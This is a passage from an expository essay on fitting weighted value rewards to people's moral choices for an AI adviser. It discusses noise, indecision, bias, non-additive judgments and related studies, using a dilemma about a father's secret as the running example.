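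Carrying this length over into training is risky, because longer weights act like a smaller β there. If the developer uses 10.8 and 7.1 with β = 1, and the three responses start out equally likely, the model will tell the sister 57% of the time, set the deadline 38% of the time and keep the secret 4% of the time. It will reproduce the user's wavering, which the user may not want from an adviser. A short vector can also come from someone who cares a lot but answered the questions while tired. It is better to take only the direction of the weights from the fit and choose β separately.

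The regression has no finite solution when a person's choices are perfectly consistent. If the user had picked the A-like option and the C-like option every time, scaling up weights that match those choices would always improve the fit. The relative sizes of the weights would also be uncertain, because every care weight above 0.57 ranks both pairs the way the user did. Software usually penalises large weights to get a finite solution, but the weights it returns then depend partly on the penalty. To learn more about such a person, the developer has to ask about pairs with other scores.

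### Values that move together

If a compassion reward gives the same scores as the care reward on the options compared so far, a person's judgments can't determine the two weights separately. The log-odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the sum of the two weights, through the term (w_care + w_compassion)Δ, where Δ is the difference between the options' scores. More answers help only if they include a pair of options for which the two rewards give different values of Δ.

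Pairs in which one value gains exactly what the other loses are also uninformative, because the answers depend only on the difference between the weights. Suppose A leads B by 0.7 on care and trails by 0.7 on loyalty. A 93% preference for A implies that the weight on care is 3.7 higher than the weight on loyalty. Weights of 3.7 and 0 would produce that preference, and so would 103.7 and 100. A user with the first weights would accept any loss of loyalty for a little more care, while a user with the second values the two almost equally. A questionnaire made up of one-for-one dilemmas will therefore fail to find the exchange rate between the values.

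Correlated values make it harder to infer weights even when a developer has unlimited data. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer weights from the behaviour of simulated agents alone. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, works out how an agent with those weights would behave, and compares how often this agent and the original agent take each action in each situation. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. They gave the algorithm each agent's complete policy, whereas a developer would have only a sample of a person's behaviour.

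In the firefighting world, the algorithm recovered the weights on professionalism and proximity to within 0.002. In the driving world, fast roads also use less fuel, so efficiency and sustainability rise and fall together. One driver had weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency, but the algorithm returned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Both sets of weights lead to the same choice of routes, so the error could not be detected from the driver's behaviour. It would matter only on a new road that was fast but wasted fuel. A language model constantly receives new kinds of prompt, so sets of weights that fit the old prompts equally well may lead to different advice on the new ones.

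### Getting more from few answers

People tire of answering questions, and much of the research is about asking fewer of them. An early approach was to use other people's answers. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, with data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. A session had 13 scenarios, too few to determine the model's 18 weights, which were for features such as being young, old or a doctor.

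Kim and colleagues assumed that each person's weights are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution for the person's group, and estimated the group's distribution and everyone's weights together. The distribution includes correlations, so if people who value infants also tend to value pregnant women, an answer about infants helps to estimate both weights. They trained the model on each person's first eight answers and tested it on the other five. Its accuracy kept improving as they raised the number of people from 4 to 128. A model that estimated each person's weights separately did not improve, because it couldn't use other people's answers. However, someone who gives few answers gets weights close to the group's average, so the method works least well for people whose morality is unusual.

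Another approach is to choose each question based on the earlier answers. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, start with a probability distribution over all possible weights. After each answer, they multiply the probability of every set of weights by the Bradley–Terry probability of that answer under those weights. They then ask about the pair whose answer is hardest to predict, which is the pair for which the less likely answer has the highest probability, averaged over the updated distribution.

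In the father's case, if every care weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a good first question compares A with B, which tie at 0.5. If the user picks A, the next pair should tie at about 0.75, for example by offering 0.1 more care for 0.3 less loyalty. If the answers contain no errors, each one halves the range, and seven narrow it to less than 0.01. One weakness of the rule is that it can also select two nearly identical responses, which are hard to choose between but whose comparison gives no information about the weights. Other methods avoid this by choosing questions for which the remaining sets of weights predict different answers with high confidence.

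Peschl and colleagues tested their method in simulated grid worlds, with a program answering the questions. In one, an agent had to rescue six people and also spend time at a fire extinguisher. After 25 comparisons, it saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 time steps at the extinguisher. A method that learned a single reward from scratch needed 1,000 comparisons to save 5.62 people, and spent only 12 steps at the extinguisher. The difference in comparisons overstates the improvement, because the first agent also had a ready-made reward for the extinguisher and 50 demonstrations of rescues. But the result illustrates an advantage of having separate value rewards, since only a few weights then remain to be learned.

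Choosing questions this way relies on the early answers being right. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose weights change partway through the questions. With five features, the better of two methods for choosing questions usually recovered and overtook random questions within about 20 comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, choosing the questions was often no better than asking random ones, and sometimes worse. The better method kept its advantage when errors occurred mainly between options of similar worth, but lost most of it when the weights varied from one question to the next.

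Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, tried such a method on real people. They asked participants to compare two sets of results for a whole transplant system (sets of value levels, in the terms used here) rather than choose which patient should get a heart. One set might offer 0.7 more years of life per donated heart but a lower transplant rate for disadvantaged patients. There were six objectives, and participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

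The algorithm has two phases:

1. For up to 30 questions, it keeps track of the region of weights consistent with the answers and chooses a pair that cuts the region near its centre.
2. It covers the possible directions with a fine grid of millions of candidates. It asks the person to rank a small sample, discards every candidate that the ranking rules out, and repeats until it has found the direction to within a distance of 0.05.

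The 26 people who finished needed an average of 40 questions, ranging from 17 to 74. Zilberstein and colleagues then asked each of them ten more random questions. The fitted weights predicted 80% of the choices, excluding 12 answers of "too close to call". The figure rose to 94% when the researchers ignored errors on pairs whose options scored nearly equal under the weights. Language models given the participants' answers and written explanations did no better. For the 13 people who had written explanations, the weights predicted 82% of the choices and the best language model predicted 79%.

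The 0.05 is guaranteed only for people who answer without error. An accuracy of 80% on new questions is useful, but it means the weights mispredicted one choice in five. Some of these errors may occur because a person's morality doesn't fit a weighted sum. Others must occur because people don't always answer the same question the same way.

### How steady the answers are

Boerstler and colleagues measured this by asking the same people the same questions repeatedly. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. Three of the six were meant to be easy and three controversial. In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five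 years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The two also differed in body weight and in the hours they could work after the transplant.

The researchers recruited 30 people for their first study and 82 for the second, but many dropped out, and the results cover 19 and 52. For each repeated pair, the researchers counted how often a person departed from their own more frequent choice. On easy pairs this happened less than 1% of the time. On the controversial pairs in the second study it happened 12 to 14% of the time, and the abstract gives a range of 10 to 18% across both studies. Tossing a coin would give a rate of at most 50%, so most people had a clear leaning. Many never changed their answer to a given controversial pair, while a few answered almost at random.

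Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the pair described above. Reversals were also more common when a person's fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals. The correlation between the consistency of answers and the difference in totals was 0.54. Some of that correlation may result from the fitting itself, because the weights were fitted partly to the repeated pairs, and inconsistent answers to a pair bring its totals closer together. But Kim and colleagues also found that Moral Machine users answered more slowly when a choice was close according to the model.

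### What unsteady answers do to the weights

Random reversals mainly shorten the weight vector. Suppose 14% of the answers from the user with twenty questions are reversed. The expected shares fall from 60% and 90% to 57% and 79%, and the fitted weights fall from 10.8 and 7.1 to 6.3 and 4.0. The vector is 43% shorter, but the care weight's share of the total only rises from 0.60 to 0.61. The developer can still find the vector's direction, but needs more answers to estimate it with the same precision.

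It's hard to avoid the problem by asking only clear questions. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, close calls reveal the most about where a person draws the line, but they also get the least steady answers. Peschl and colleagues' simulations give some idea of how much unsteady answers matter. Replacing a tenth of the answers with random ones made the fit much worse. With three tenths replaced, which reverses about 15% of answers, the questions they had chosen still did slightly better than randomly chosen questions answered without errors.

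A real change of mind is a bigger problem. Suppose the user's care weight is 0.7 in the first week and 0.4 in the second. Telling the sister scores highest with the first week's weights, and keeping the secret scores highest with the second week's. If the developer pools the answers from both weeks, the fitted care weight is about 0.55, and the assistant recommends the Friday deadline, which doesn't score highest in either week.

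To look for such changes, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. When a fixed rule, applied without error, answered the same questions, the models fitted to its answers agreed with each other on 89%. Boerstler and colleagues take the drop from 89% to 80% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

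The data don't fully support that conclusion. The fixed rule produces no errors, so ordinary noise would push agreement below 89% even if people's weights were constant. A fairer benchmark would be simulated people with constant weights who reverse as many answers as the participants did. The comparison between people is also uneven, because each person's overall model used all of their sessions, while each single-session model used only about 60 answers. This makes people look less consistent with themselves than they are.

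The third possibility is that some people have no settled view on the hard cases. Boerstler and colleagues mention weak or uncertain preferences as a possible cause, along with indifference. Their data don't settle the matter, but a developer can tell the possibilities apart by asking further questions:

- Noise should produce as many reversals within a session as between sessions. With a change of mind, most reversals should fall between sessions, and the new answers should persist.
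- Someone who finds two options equally good should choose the first as soon as it gets slightly better. Someone without a settled view may remain just as torn.

Collecting more answers helps with noise, and giving recent answers more weight helps when the person has changed their mind. If the person has no settled view, more forced choices may only produce a precise estimate of weights the person doesn't have.

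### Letting people say that they cannot decide

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026), a person has several priorities, each with its own authority, and these can conflict too strongly for the person to choose. With weights that sum to 1, the model uses two quantities:

$$\text{total} = \sum_i w_i\,|\Delta_i|, \qquad \text{balance} = \Big|\sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i\Big|$$

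The total measures how much is at stake, and the balance measures how far one side outweighs the other. If the total is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is above the threshold but the balance is a small fraction of the total, the person is in conflict. Otherwise, they can decide.

Suppose a user has weights of 0.6 on care and 0.4 on loyalty, and both thresholds are 0.25. Between A and C, the total is 0.34 and the balance is 0.02, about 6% of the total, so the user is in conflict. The user is also in conflict between A and B, where the balance is 20% of the total. Between C and B it is 33%, so the user can choose, and prefers the Friday deadline (C) to keeping the secret (B). The weighted reward ranks telling the sister (A) highest, although this user can't decide between it and either alternative.

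Conflict of this kind seems to be common. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people talked through kidney decisions, and 18 of the people showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth. One participant said of a choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

To estimate the loss from forcing people to answer when they can't decide, Flanigan and Si simulated people with 40 different sets of weights on five features. When the simulated people could decide, they answered by the Bradley–Terry formula. When they couldn't, they used one of the rules in the table, and the learning algorithm treated those answers like any others. Each loss is a share of the range from the worst available choice to the best.

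| When undecided, the person | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| follows their most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| picks the option most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses were small, but the inferred weights were wrong by 14 to 24% of the maximum possible error. Coin tosses caused no systematic bias, but when people fell back on their most important priority, its inferred weight was 0.13 too high. These errors may be tolerable for advice on everyday matters. They are more serious if the developer shows people the weights as a description of their morality, or if a few decisions carry very high stakes.

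Allowing people to say "I cannot decide" avoids the distortion and speeds up learning. This answer indicates that the two sides nearly balance, which limits the weights from both directions, while a choice limits them from only one. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced choices, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the algorithm assumed. Discarding the undecided answers raised the error to 0.34. Letting people report conflict and indifference separately made almost no difference, so a single undecided option is enough.

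These results come from simulations, and Flanigan and Si warn that real people might press the button to save effort. The heart transplant study offers some reassurance, because participants chose "too close to call" for only 12 of the 260 test questions. The gain also depends on choosing the questions well, and it disappeared when the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything. Developers still have good reason to include the button, provided they treat its use as information about the weights.

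### Morality or bias

A regression finds weights that reproduce a person's choices, whether those choices come from principle or prejudice. The Moral Machine's characters differ in gender, fitness and social status. If someone consistently spares athletes, a model with a feature for fitness will give it a positive weight, whether the person would defend this preference or be embarrassed by it. Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved hard cases in favour of whoever resembled them. In 35 of 40 runs, the resulting weights leaned towards those people's own characteristics.

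Named value rewards give some protection against bias, because a bias that isn't on the list can't have its own weight. Peschl and colleagues tried to teach an agent to break vases by always preferring the behaviour that broke more of them. The agent ended up breaking fewer, because both of its reward functions had come from demonstrations that avoided vases. But a bias can still affect the weights if it leads to the same choices as one of the named values. Suppose a user dreads difficult conversations and always picks the answer that avoids one. In the father's case, that means keeping the secret, so the fit gives this user a high weight on loyalty.

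Relying on choices still has advantages over asking people about their values directly. People's ratings of importance barely respond to how much is at stake, but their choices between concrete options do. Choices can also show priorities that a person has never put into words. Keswani and colleagues also note earlier research suggesting that values are fairly stable but people apply them inconsistently. If so, fitting weights to many choices should average out much of the inconsistency and reveal the values, though it won't remove a bias that pushes every choice the same way.

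Asking people to confirm each choice does little to correct this. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues used a window to ask participants whether they really wanted to give the kidney to the patient they had picked. Participants went back less than 2% of the time, even on pairs where they would often choose differently in another session. Varying something the person thinks should be irrelevant would probably work better. A developer could put the father's dilemma to the user again with a colleague in place of the father, or with a promise that nobody would learn who told. If the fitted weights change, the developer can show the user both sets and ask which one the assistant should follow.

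A user who protects a father's secret but not a colleague's may regard the difference as favouritism and want it removed, or may say that this is what loyalty to a parent means. The user's choices are the same under either view, so the developer needs to know which one the user holds before deciding what to correct.

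## Testing whether fixed weights can express a morality

The developer applies one list of weights to every prompt, whether those weights come from an interview, a set of targets or a person's choices. That can only work if the person's judgments are at least approximately additive. Adding can fit more judgments than it may seem, because someone can reach different verdicts in two cases with the same weights. But no fixed weights fit some moral views, and a developer needs to be able to recognise those views.

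### When values can be added

Decision theorists have worked out which preferences a sum can represent. The main condition is *preferential independence*, which means that how a person trades some values against one another doesn't depend on the levels of the other values, as long as those levels are the same for all the options.

Suppose a donor is choosing between clinics and cares about how many patients a clinic treats, whether it is in the donor's home town, and whether it admits patients fairly, by need, or favours the director's friends. The donor would give up 10 patients to have the clinic in the home town, whether or not admissions are fair, and 30 patients for fair admissions in either town. A clinic's score is then its number of patients, plus 10 if it is in the home town, plus 30 if it is fair. A fair clinic elsewhere with 100 patients scores 130 and beats an unfair one in the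 home town with 115 patients, which scores 125. This sum fully captures the donor's moral judgments about care, loyalty and fairness. It would not if the donor thought that a local clinic deserved loyalty only when it was fair.

With three or more values, preferential independence guarantees (given some technical assumptions) that each value has a scoring function such that the sum of the scores ranks all the options as the person does. With two values the condition is too weak, because once one of them is fixed there is nothing left to trade. Morton describes the stronger requirement for this case, the Reidemeister condition. Take two steps up the care scale, c₁ and c₂, and two steps up the loyalty scale, l₁ and l₂. Suppose the person finds that c₁ exactly makes up for losing l₁, that c₂ also makes up for l₁, and that c₁ also makes up for l₂. If values add, every step has a fixed size, so

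$$c_1 = l_1,\quad c_2 = l_1,\quad c_1 = l_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c_2 = l_2$$

A person who then denies that c₂ makes up for l₂ has preferences that no sum can represent. Morton imagines a house buyer of this kind. In a cheap house, extra space is valuable because the buyer can afford to give parties in it, but in an expensive one it only means more cleaning.

The theorem shows that suitable scoring functions exist, but the developer's value rewards may not be those functions. Suppose someone judges a response by its care score multiplied by its loyalty score. No weights on the original scores reproduce this person's ranking, but equal weights on the logarithms do, since ln(care × loyalty) = ln(care) + ln(loyalty). They even select the compromise with scores of 0.5 and 0.5, which no weights select on the original scale. So before concluding that a person's morality isn't additive, a developer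 should check whether transforming the scores nonlinearly makes it additive. This doesn't always work. For example, health economists multiply years of life by quality of life because zero extra years are worth nothing at any quality, and zero has no logarithm.

### When the importance of a value changes

*The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) criticizes a common argument in ethics, in which a philosopher compares two cases that differ in one factor, finds one worse, and concludes that the factor matters in general. The conclusion follows only if the factor contributes the same amount in every case. Kagan uses self-defence as a counterexample. Killing usually seems worse than letting someone die, but if the person is trying to murder you, pushing them into a pit seems no worse than failing to warn them about it. A developer who fits weights to one set of dilemmas and applies them to all others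 makes the same inference.

Against weighted rewards, the argument needs three premises:

- A weighted sum counts a given step in the loyalty reward equally in every situation.
- Some people care about that step in one situation but not in another.
- The loyalty reward gives the step the same size in both situations.

If all three are true, no fixed weights match these people's judgments. The first is true by definition. The second is harder to establish than it looks, because a consideration that is outweighed may still have its full weight.

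In a variant of the father's case, the sister has no children. Telling her would still help a little, since she could support him, so telling scores 0.6 for care and keeping the secret scores 0.4. The loyalty scores are 0.2 and 0.9, as before. A user who would keep the secret here but tell the sister if she had children need not have changed the weight on loyalty. A care weight of 0.6 gives both verdicts, as does any care weight between 0.5 and 0.78. The verdicts differ because care gives a stronger reason to tell the sister when she has children.

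*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) uses a well-known example of this kind, in which you can save a drowning child only by breaking a promise to meet a friend for dinner. You should save the child, but the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which explains why you feel you owe your friend an apology.

Other people may think that a promise to hide a danger to children has no force at all. To find out whether someone thinks this, the developer can ask them to compare two responses that protect the children equally well. Response A, telling the sister, scores 0.9 for care and 0.2 for loyalty. In a new response, E, the user asks the sister not to leave the children with their grandfather but doesn't say why. E scores 0.9 for care and 0.4 for loyalty. Someone who thinks the promise still counts but is outweighed will prefer E. Someone who thinks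 the danger cancels the promise will rate A and E equally, which requires a loyalty weight of zero. But if the same person would keep the secret from a childless sister, the loyalty weight has to be at least 0.22, so no fixed weight fits both judgments.

*Holism about reasons* is the view that what a consideration contributes can depend on which other considerations are present, and can even reverse direction. For example, someone who admires loyalty may think that an accountant who helps a fraudster out of loyalty behaves worse than one who does it for money. The parts of a single response can interact too. *The Significance of Value Additivity* traces the idea to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who in 1903 described wholes whose value differs from the sum of their parts' values, as when a knife and fork are much more useful together than apart. An admission and an apology may work the same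 way in advice about a quarrel.

### Two ways to keep the sum

A natural reply is that the loyalty reward describes the situation too crudely. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers someone who seems to want only to be rich and to be famous, but for whom the value of being both isn't the sum of the values of each. Schwarz suggests that we have described the desires wrongly, and that the person may want something more specific or may also want not to be both. In the father's case, the developer could replace loyalty with "keeping promises that endanger no child". A and E would then score equally on this reward, and fixed weights would work again.

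This is mathematically possible because a value reward takes both the prompt and the response as input and can depend on them in any way. That freedom is also the reply's weakness. Schwarz accepts that additivity is compatible with any assignment of value to complete descriptions of the world, since we can always treat the whole description as the one thing that has value. For a developer, this would mean putting the person's entire morality into a single reward function with a weight of 1, which would fit perfectly but leave nobody able to learn anything from the sum.

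Even a modest refinement applies to users who disagree with it, because all users share the same reward functions. A user who believes that promises bind even when children are at risk can't restore that view by raising the weight on the new loyalty reward. The developer has settled a disagreement between users inside the scoring function, and changing the weights can't undo that. The alternative is to keep the old rewards and add a separately weighted term for each pair of values, such as care × loyalty. Users can then differ about exceptions, but six values form 15 pairs, so each user needs 21 weights instead of six.

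The developer can also let the weights depend on the prompt. Tucker, in *A Holist Balance Scale*, argues that holism is compatible with weighing reasons on a single scale. Each reason has a default weight that never changes, and its weight in a particular context depends on both the default and the context. In the notation used here, the weight on loyalty for prompt x would be

$$w_{\text{loyalty}}(x) = m(x)\,\bar{w}_{\text{loyalty}}$$

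where the default weight w̄ belongs to the person and the multiplier m(x) depends on the situation. For the person who thinks danger cancels the promise, m is 0 when a child is at risk and 1 otherwise.

If the weights can vary freely, however, they explain nothing. In the father's case, each of the three responses scores highest at some care weight, so some weight fits whichever response the user prefers. A developer who chooses new weights for each of a hundred prompts can match almost any hundred answers, but can't predict the user's answer to the next prompt. With one default ratio and one multiplier for danger to children, the developer has only two numbers to fit. Most patterns of a hundred answers would then contradict the theory, so a good fit would be evidence for it.

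Weights that depend only on the prompt also miss exceptions that the response creates. If the assistant proposes that the sister first arrange other childcare, the danger is gone and the promise may be binding again, even though the prompt is the same. The best approach is probably to start with fixed weights and allow a few exceptions that the developer can state in words, keeping each one only if it improves predictions on new prompts.

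### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people would refuse to trade a child's safety against a promise at any rate. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), whose work Knoks and Slavkovik review, represent such views with a strict ordering of values. The system does as well as possible on the most important value, uses the second only to choose among policies that tie on the first, and so on down the list. This ordering is called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. If care ranks first, the assistant would tell the sister, and it would choose E over A because they tie on care and E is more loyal.

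With scores from a trained classifier, strict ordering has an unwelcome result. Two responses almost never tie exactly, so a care score of 0.9001 beats one of 0.9000 whatever the loyalty scores are, and every value after the first becomes irrelevant. The developer could treat care scores within 0.05 of each other as tied, but this can produce preferences that go round in a circle:

| Response | Care | Loyalty |
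|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.94 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.98 | 0.3 |

P beats Q on loyalty because their care scores count as tied, and Q beats R for the same reason. But R beats P on care, because their care scores differ by 0.08, which is too much to count as a tie. No reward function of any kind can represent this cycle of preferences, since each response would need a higher reward than the one it beats.

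Weights can reproduce a strict ordering when the scores come in steps. If two different care scores always differ by at least 0.01 and loyalty scores by at most 1, a care weight more than 100 times the loyalty weight ensures that loyalty only breaks ties. On a continuous scale, no finite weights are large enough. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective* (Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon, 2024) describes an earlier algorithm by Rodriguez-Soto's group that computes weights to guarantee that an agent behaves according to a given value system.

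Many people who say a child's safety is not for sale may mean only that a response must be safe enough before anything else counts. The developer can set a minimum of 0.6 for care and pick the most loyal response that meets it. In the father's case, this rule selects the Friday deadline. A minimum avoids both the circles and undue attention to tiny differences, but someone has to decide how high to set it.

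Knoks and Slavkovik approve of one feature of the ordered system, its use of several reward functions. They argue that a reward can't stand for rightness, because rewards come in degrees and an action is either right or wrong. They suggest that a reward most closely resembles goodness *in a respect*. Going for a run is good in one respect (health) and bad in another (discomfort). A single reward function can represent only one respect, but a vector of value rewards can represent many, and these can explain an overall verdict. For example, saving the child was right because the good it did mattered more than the broken promise. On this account, a loyalty score of 0.9 is one of several contributions to the verdict on a response, and doesn't mean that the response is 90% right.

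They object that a strict ordering makes the relative importance of values the same in every context. The child's welfare mattered more than the promise at the pond, but philosophers generally accept that the promise could matter more in other situations. This criticism applies less to fixed weights. If the child has only grazed a knee and the promise was to testify at a trial, a weighted sum can favour the promise because so much more loyalty is at stake, but an ordering that puts care first cannot. The criticism applies to fixed weights only where the importance of a value changes but the amounts at stake do not, as with the promise that danger cancels.

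### Options with no exact exchange rate

A person may be willing to trade one value for another without having a precise rate for the trade. Philosophers call two values *incommensurable* when they have no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* mentions one version of this idea, the philosopher Ruth Chang's notion of reasons being *on a par*. Two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

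A small improvement to one option may not lead a user to judge it better, as with people who have no settled view. A user may think that neither telling the sister nor the Friday deadline is better, and still think so after the developer improves the first option slightly, for example by having the user tell the sister in person instead of by text. A weighted sum can't reproduce this, because it ranks one option higher unless the two tie exactly, and any improvement breaks a tie.

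One way to model such a person is to use a range of weights and count one response as better only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. Let the care weight run from 0.52 to 0.65. The Friday deadline scores 0.60 throughout, while telling the sister scores from 0.56 to 0.66, so neither is better. If the improvement raises the care score for telling the sister from 0.90 to 0.92, its total score runs from 0.57 to 0.67, and still neither is better. Both options beat keeping the secret across the whole range. The range ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked, which represents this user more faithfully than a single weight does.

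The assistant still has to recommend something when neither of two responses is better, and it can do harm if it treats each such choice as free. It could recommend the deadline over the improved version of telling the sister, and later recommend the original version of telling her over the deadline. It would then have led the user from the improved version to the original, which is worse on care and no better on loyalty. Picking one weight from the range and keeping to it prevents this. The developer should present that weight as a convention, since the person would have accepted others.

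### Values that concern the whole pattern of answers

All these problems arise within a single decision, but equal treatment, the value of treating like cases alike, raises a problem across decisions. Suppose one user asks about a father who drinks and another asks the same question about a mother. A person who cares about equal treatment may not mind whether the assistant advises telling (T) or keeping the secret (K), as long as both users get the same advice.

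No value reward can express this. Call the two prompts x₁ and x₂, and suppose some reward r gave a higher total whenever the advice matched. If the first user gets T, matching must beat not matching, so

$$r(x_1,T) + r(x_2,T) > r(x_1,T) + r(x_2,K) \;\Longrightarrow\; r(x_2,T) > r(x_2,K)$$

If the first user gets K, the same reasoning gives

$$r(x_1,K) + r(x_2,K) > r(x_1,K) + r(x_2,T) \;\Longrightarrow\; r(x_2,K) > r(x_2,T)$$

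The two conclusions contradict each other. Finer descriptions don't help, because the proof already allows r to depend on the prompt and the response in any way. The answer that somebody else received is what matters, and it isn't an input to r.

Flanigan and Si call such priorities *inseparable* because what they favour in one case depends on what the system does in others. Their examples also include proportionality (each group should get its proper share) and egalitarianism (nobody should get too little in the long run). Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery truck that must serve two clients without neglecting either. A truck that always acts the same way in the same state will serve only one of them, so it has to keep track of past deliveries. A chat assistant that handles each conversation separately has no record of what it did in the others.

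Pairwise comparisons may fail to reveal these priorities at all. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, a system hands out two goods, one at a time, and each can go to a member of your family or to a stranger. Suppose 90% of your concern is that both people get something, and 10% is that your family benefits. With each priority scored from 0 to 1, splitting the goods is worth 0.95 to you, giving both to your relative is worth 0.10, and giving both to the stranger is worth nothing. When you are asked who should get the first good, the more equal choice depends on who will get the second. If the stranger will, it is more equal to give the first to your relative, and if your relative will, it is more equal by the same amount to give the first to the stranger. You don't know which will happen, so the two considerations cancel and your answer follows your small preference for family. The same happens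 when you are asked about the second good. Weights fitted to your answers match them perfectly, but a system using those weights gives both goods to your relative.

Flanigan and Si prove that in such cases people give the same answers as they would without the hidden priority. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the priority's weight could still be anything from zero to almost one. The proof assumes that people give no background rule more attention than any other. Someone who suspects that the system already favours families like theirs might answer differently, and their answers would then carry some information about the priority. But a developer can't count on people having such suspicions or on knowing what they are.

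Flanigan and Si still add priorities together, but they score a complete decision rule on each priority rather than a single decision. Their work is therefore an objection to scoring responses one at a time, not to using weights. A developer could measure equal treatment as the share of matched pairs of prompts that get matching advice, and give that share its own weight. To find the weight, the developer would have to ask people about whole patterns of answers.

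### What people and models do

We need evidence to know how often real moral judgments depart from a weighted sum. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Each person discussed which features of a patient matter, then thought aloud through three choices between two patients. The patients could differ in six features: years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The first choice set two features that the participant considered relevant against each other. The other two choices were the same for everyone, and the researchers picked them because people in the study by Boerstler and colleagues had often reversed their answers to them. The 20 participants split 14 to 6 on one of these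 choices and 12 to 8 on the other.

Ten of the 20 participants treated features non-linearly, for example by applying thresholds. Some counted only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Two thought that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Several ignored small differences even in features they considered important. One ranked years of life first and considered dependents only when the years were close, while another valued waiting time but would override it for someone in urgent need. Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions.

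Fixed weights can account for some of this evidence. If a person considers only whether a patient has dependents, the developer can score that feature as yes or no and still use a weighted sum. "Young dependents" can be a separate feature. One participant reported putting more weight on waiting time in the third comparison because the patients were more alike in other ways. But a fixed weight has the same effect, since any feature is more likely to decide the choice when the others are nearly equal. Ignoring small differences is a more serious departure from fixed weights, because it can lead to circular preferences like those among P, Q and R. When the interviewers showed participants five descriptions of decision strategies, many chose assigning and adding weights as the closest to their own, although they could give only relative weights. Three choices per person are also too few to test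 whether a weighted sum would have predicted their decisions.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models which of two people is morally better. In one set of comparisons, each person had done one of 229 acts. In the other, each person had one of 160 profiles, each made up of two acts. The researchers used 29,134 choices to calculate Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player's rating rises with each win. They checked whether a profile's rating matched the sum of its two acts' ratings.

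The sum explained most of the variation in the profiles' ratings (73%, averaged over models). But Zhang and colleagues also found a consistent departure from it when they compared people who had done something heroic and something slightly wrong with people who had done two slightly good things. The summed ratings of the two groups were almost identical, at 2119 and 2120, yet all ten models preferred the first group, by 35 points on average. This effect is small, since a 35-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of comparisons.

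The 73% figure is weak evidence that the models add. As Zhang and colleagues note, any rule in which every act counts will correlate well with a sum. For example, a judge might rate each response by the lower of its care and loyalty scores. If the two scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best weighted sum explains 75% of the variation in those ratings, even though the judge never adds the scores. Comparisons like the one between the two groups are better evidence, because the totals match and only the combination differs.

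There are several reasons not to draw conclusions about people from these models. When 25 people judged five comparisons of the heroic kind, they agreed with the models in 78 of 125 choices, or 62%, while all ten models took the same side on each. On five comparisons where one total was much higher, people agreed with the models 91% of the time. So people and models mostly agree on easy comparisons, but agree less when the answer depends on how the acts are combined. Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments from the 1970s in which people judged a person mainly by their worst deed, and good deeds only partly made up for it. Judging someone's character is also a different task from deciding what someone should do about a father's secret. Finally, two acts per profile are too few to distinguish adding from averaging, because the average is always half the sum.

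### Checking a fitted set of weights

No one has shown how many people's moralities a weighted sum fits well enough for giving advice, so a developer has to check each case. Overall accuracy isn't a sufficient check, because the sum can predict most answers of someone who doesn't judge by adding up values. It is more useful to check whether the errors are concentrated in one type of prompt. For example, if the weights mispredict 10 of a group's 100 new answers to prompts where no child is at risk, and 30 of 100 where one is, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times. If nearly all the extra errors come from overrating loyalty, the developer has probably found an exception like the cancelled promise. The comparison should use pairs of options with similar gaps in weighted reward, because people answer less consistently when options are close, and one type of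 prompt may contain more close choices.

Other checks look for specific violations:

- Ask for the same trade-off between two values with a third value set high and then low. If the exchange rate changes, preferential independence fails.
- Look for circles, where a person prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P. Careless answers produce some, but a circle that survives when the person answers again rules out every reward function.
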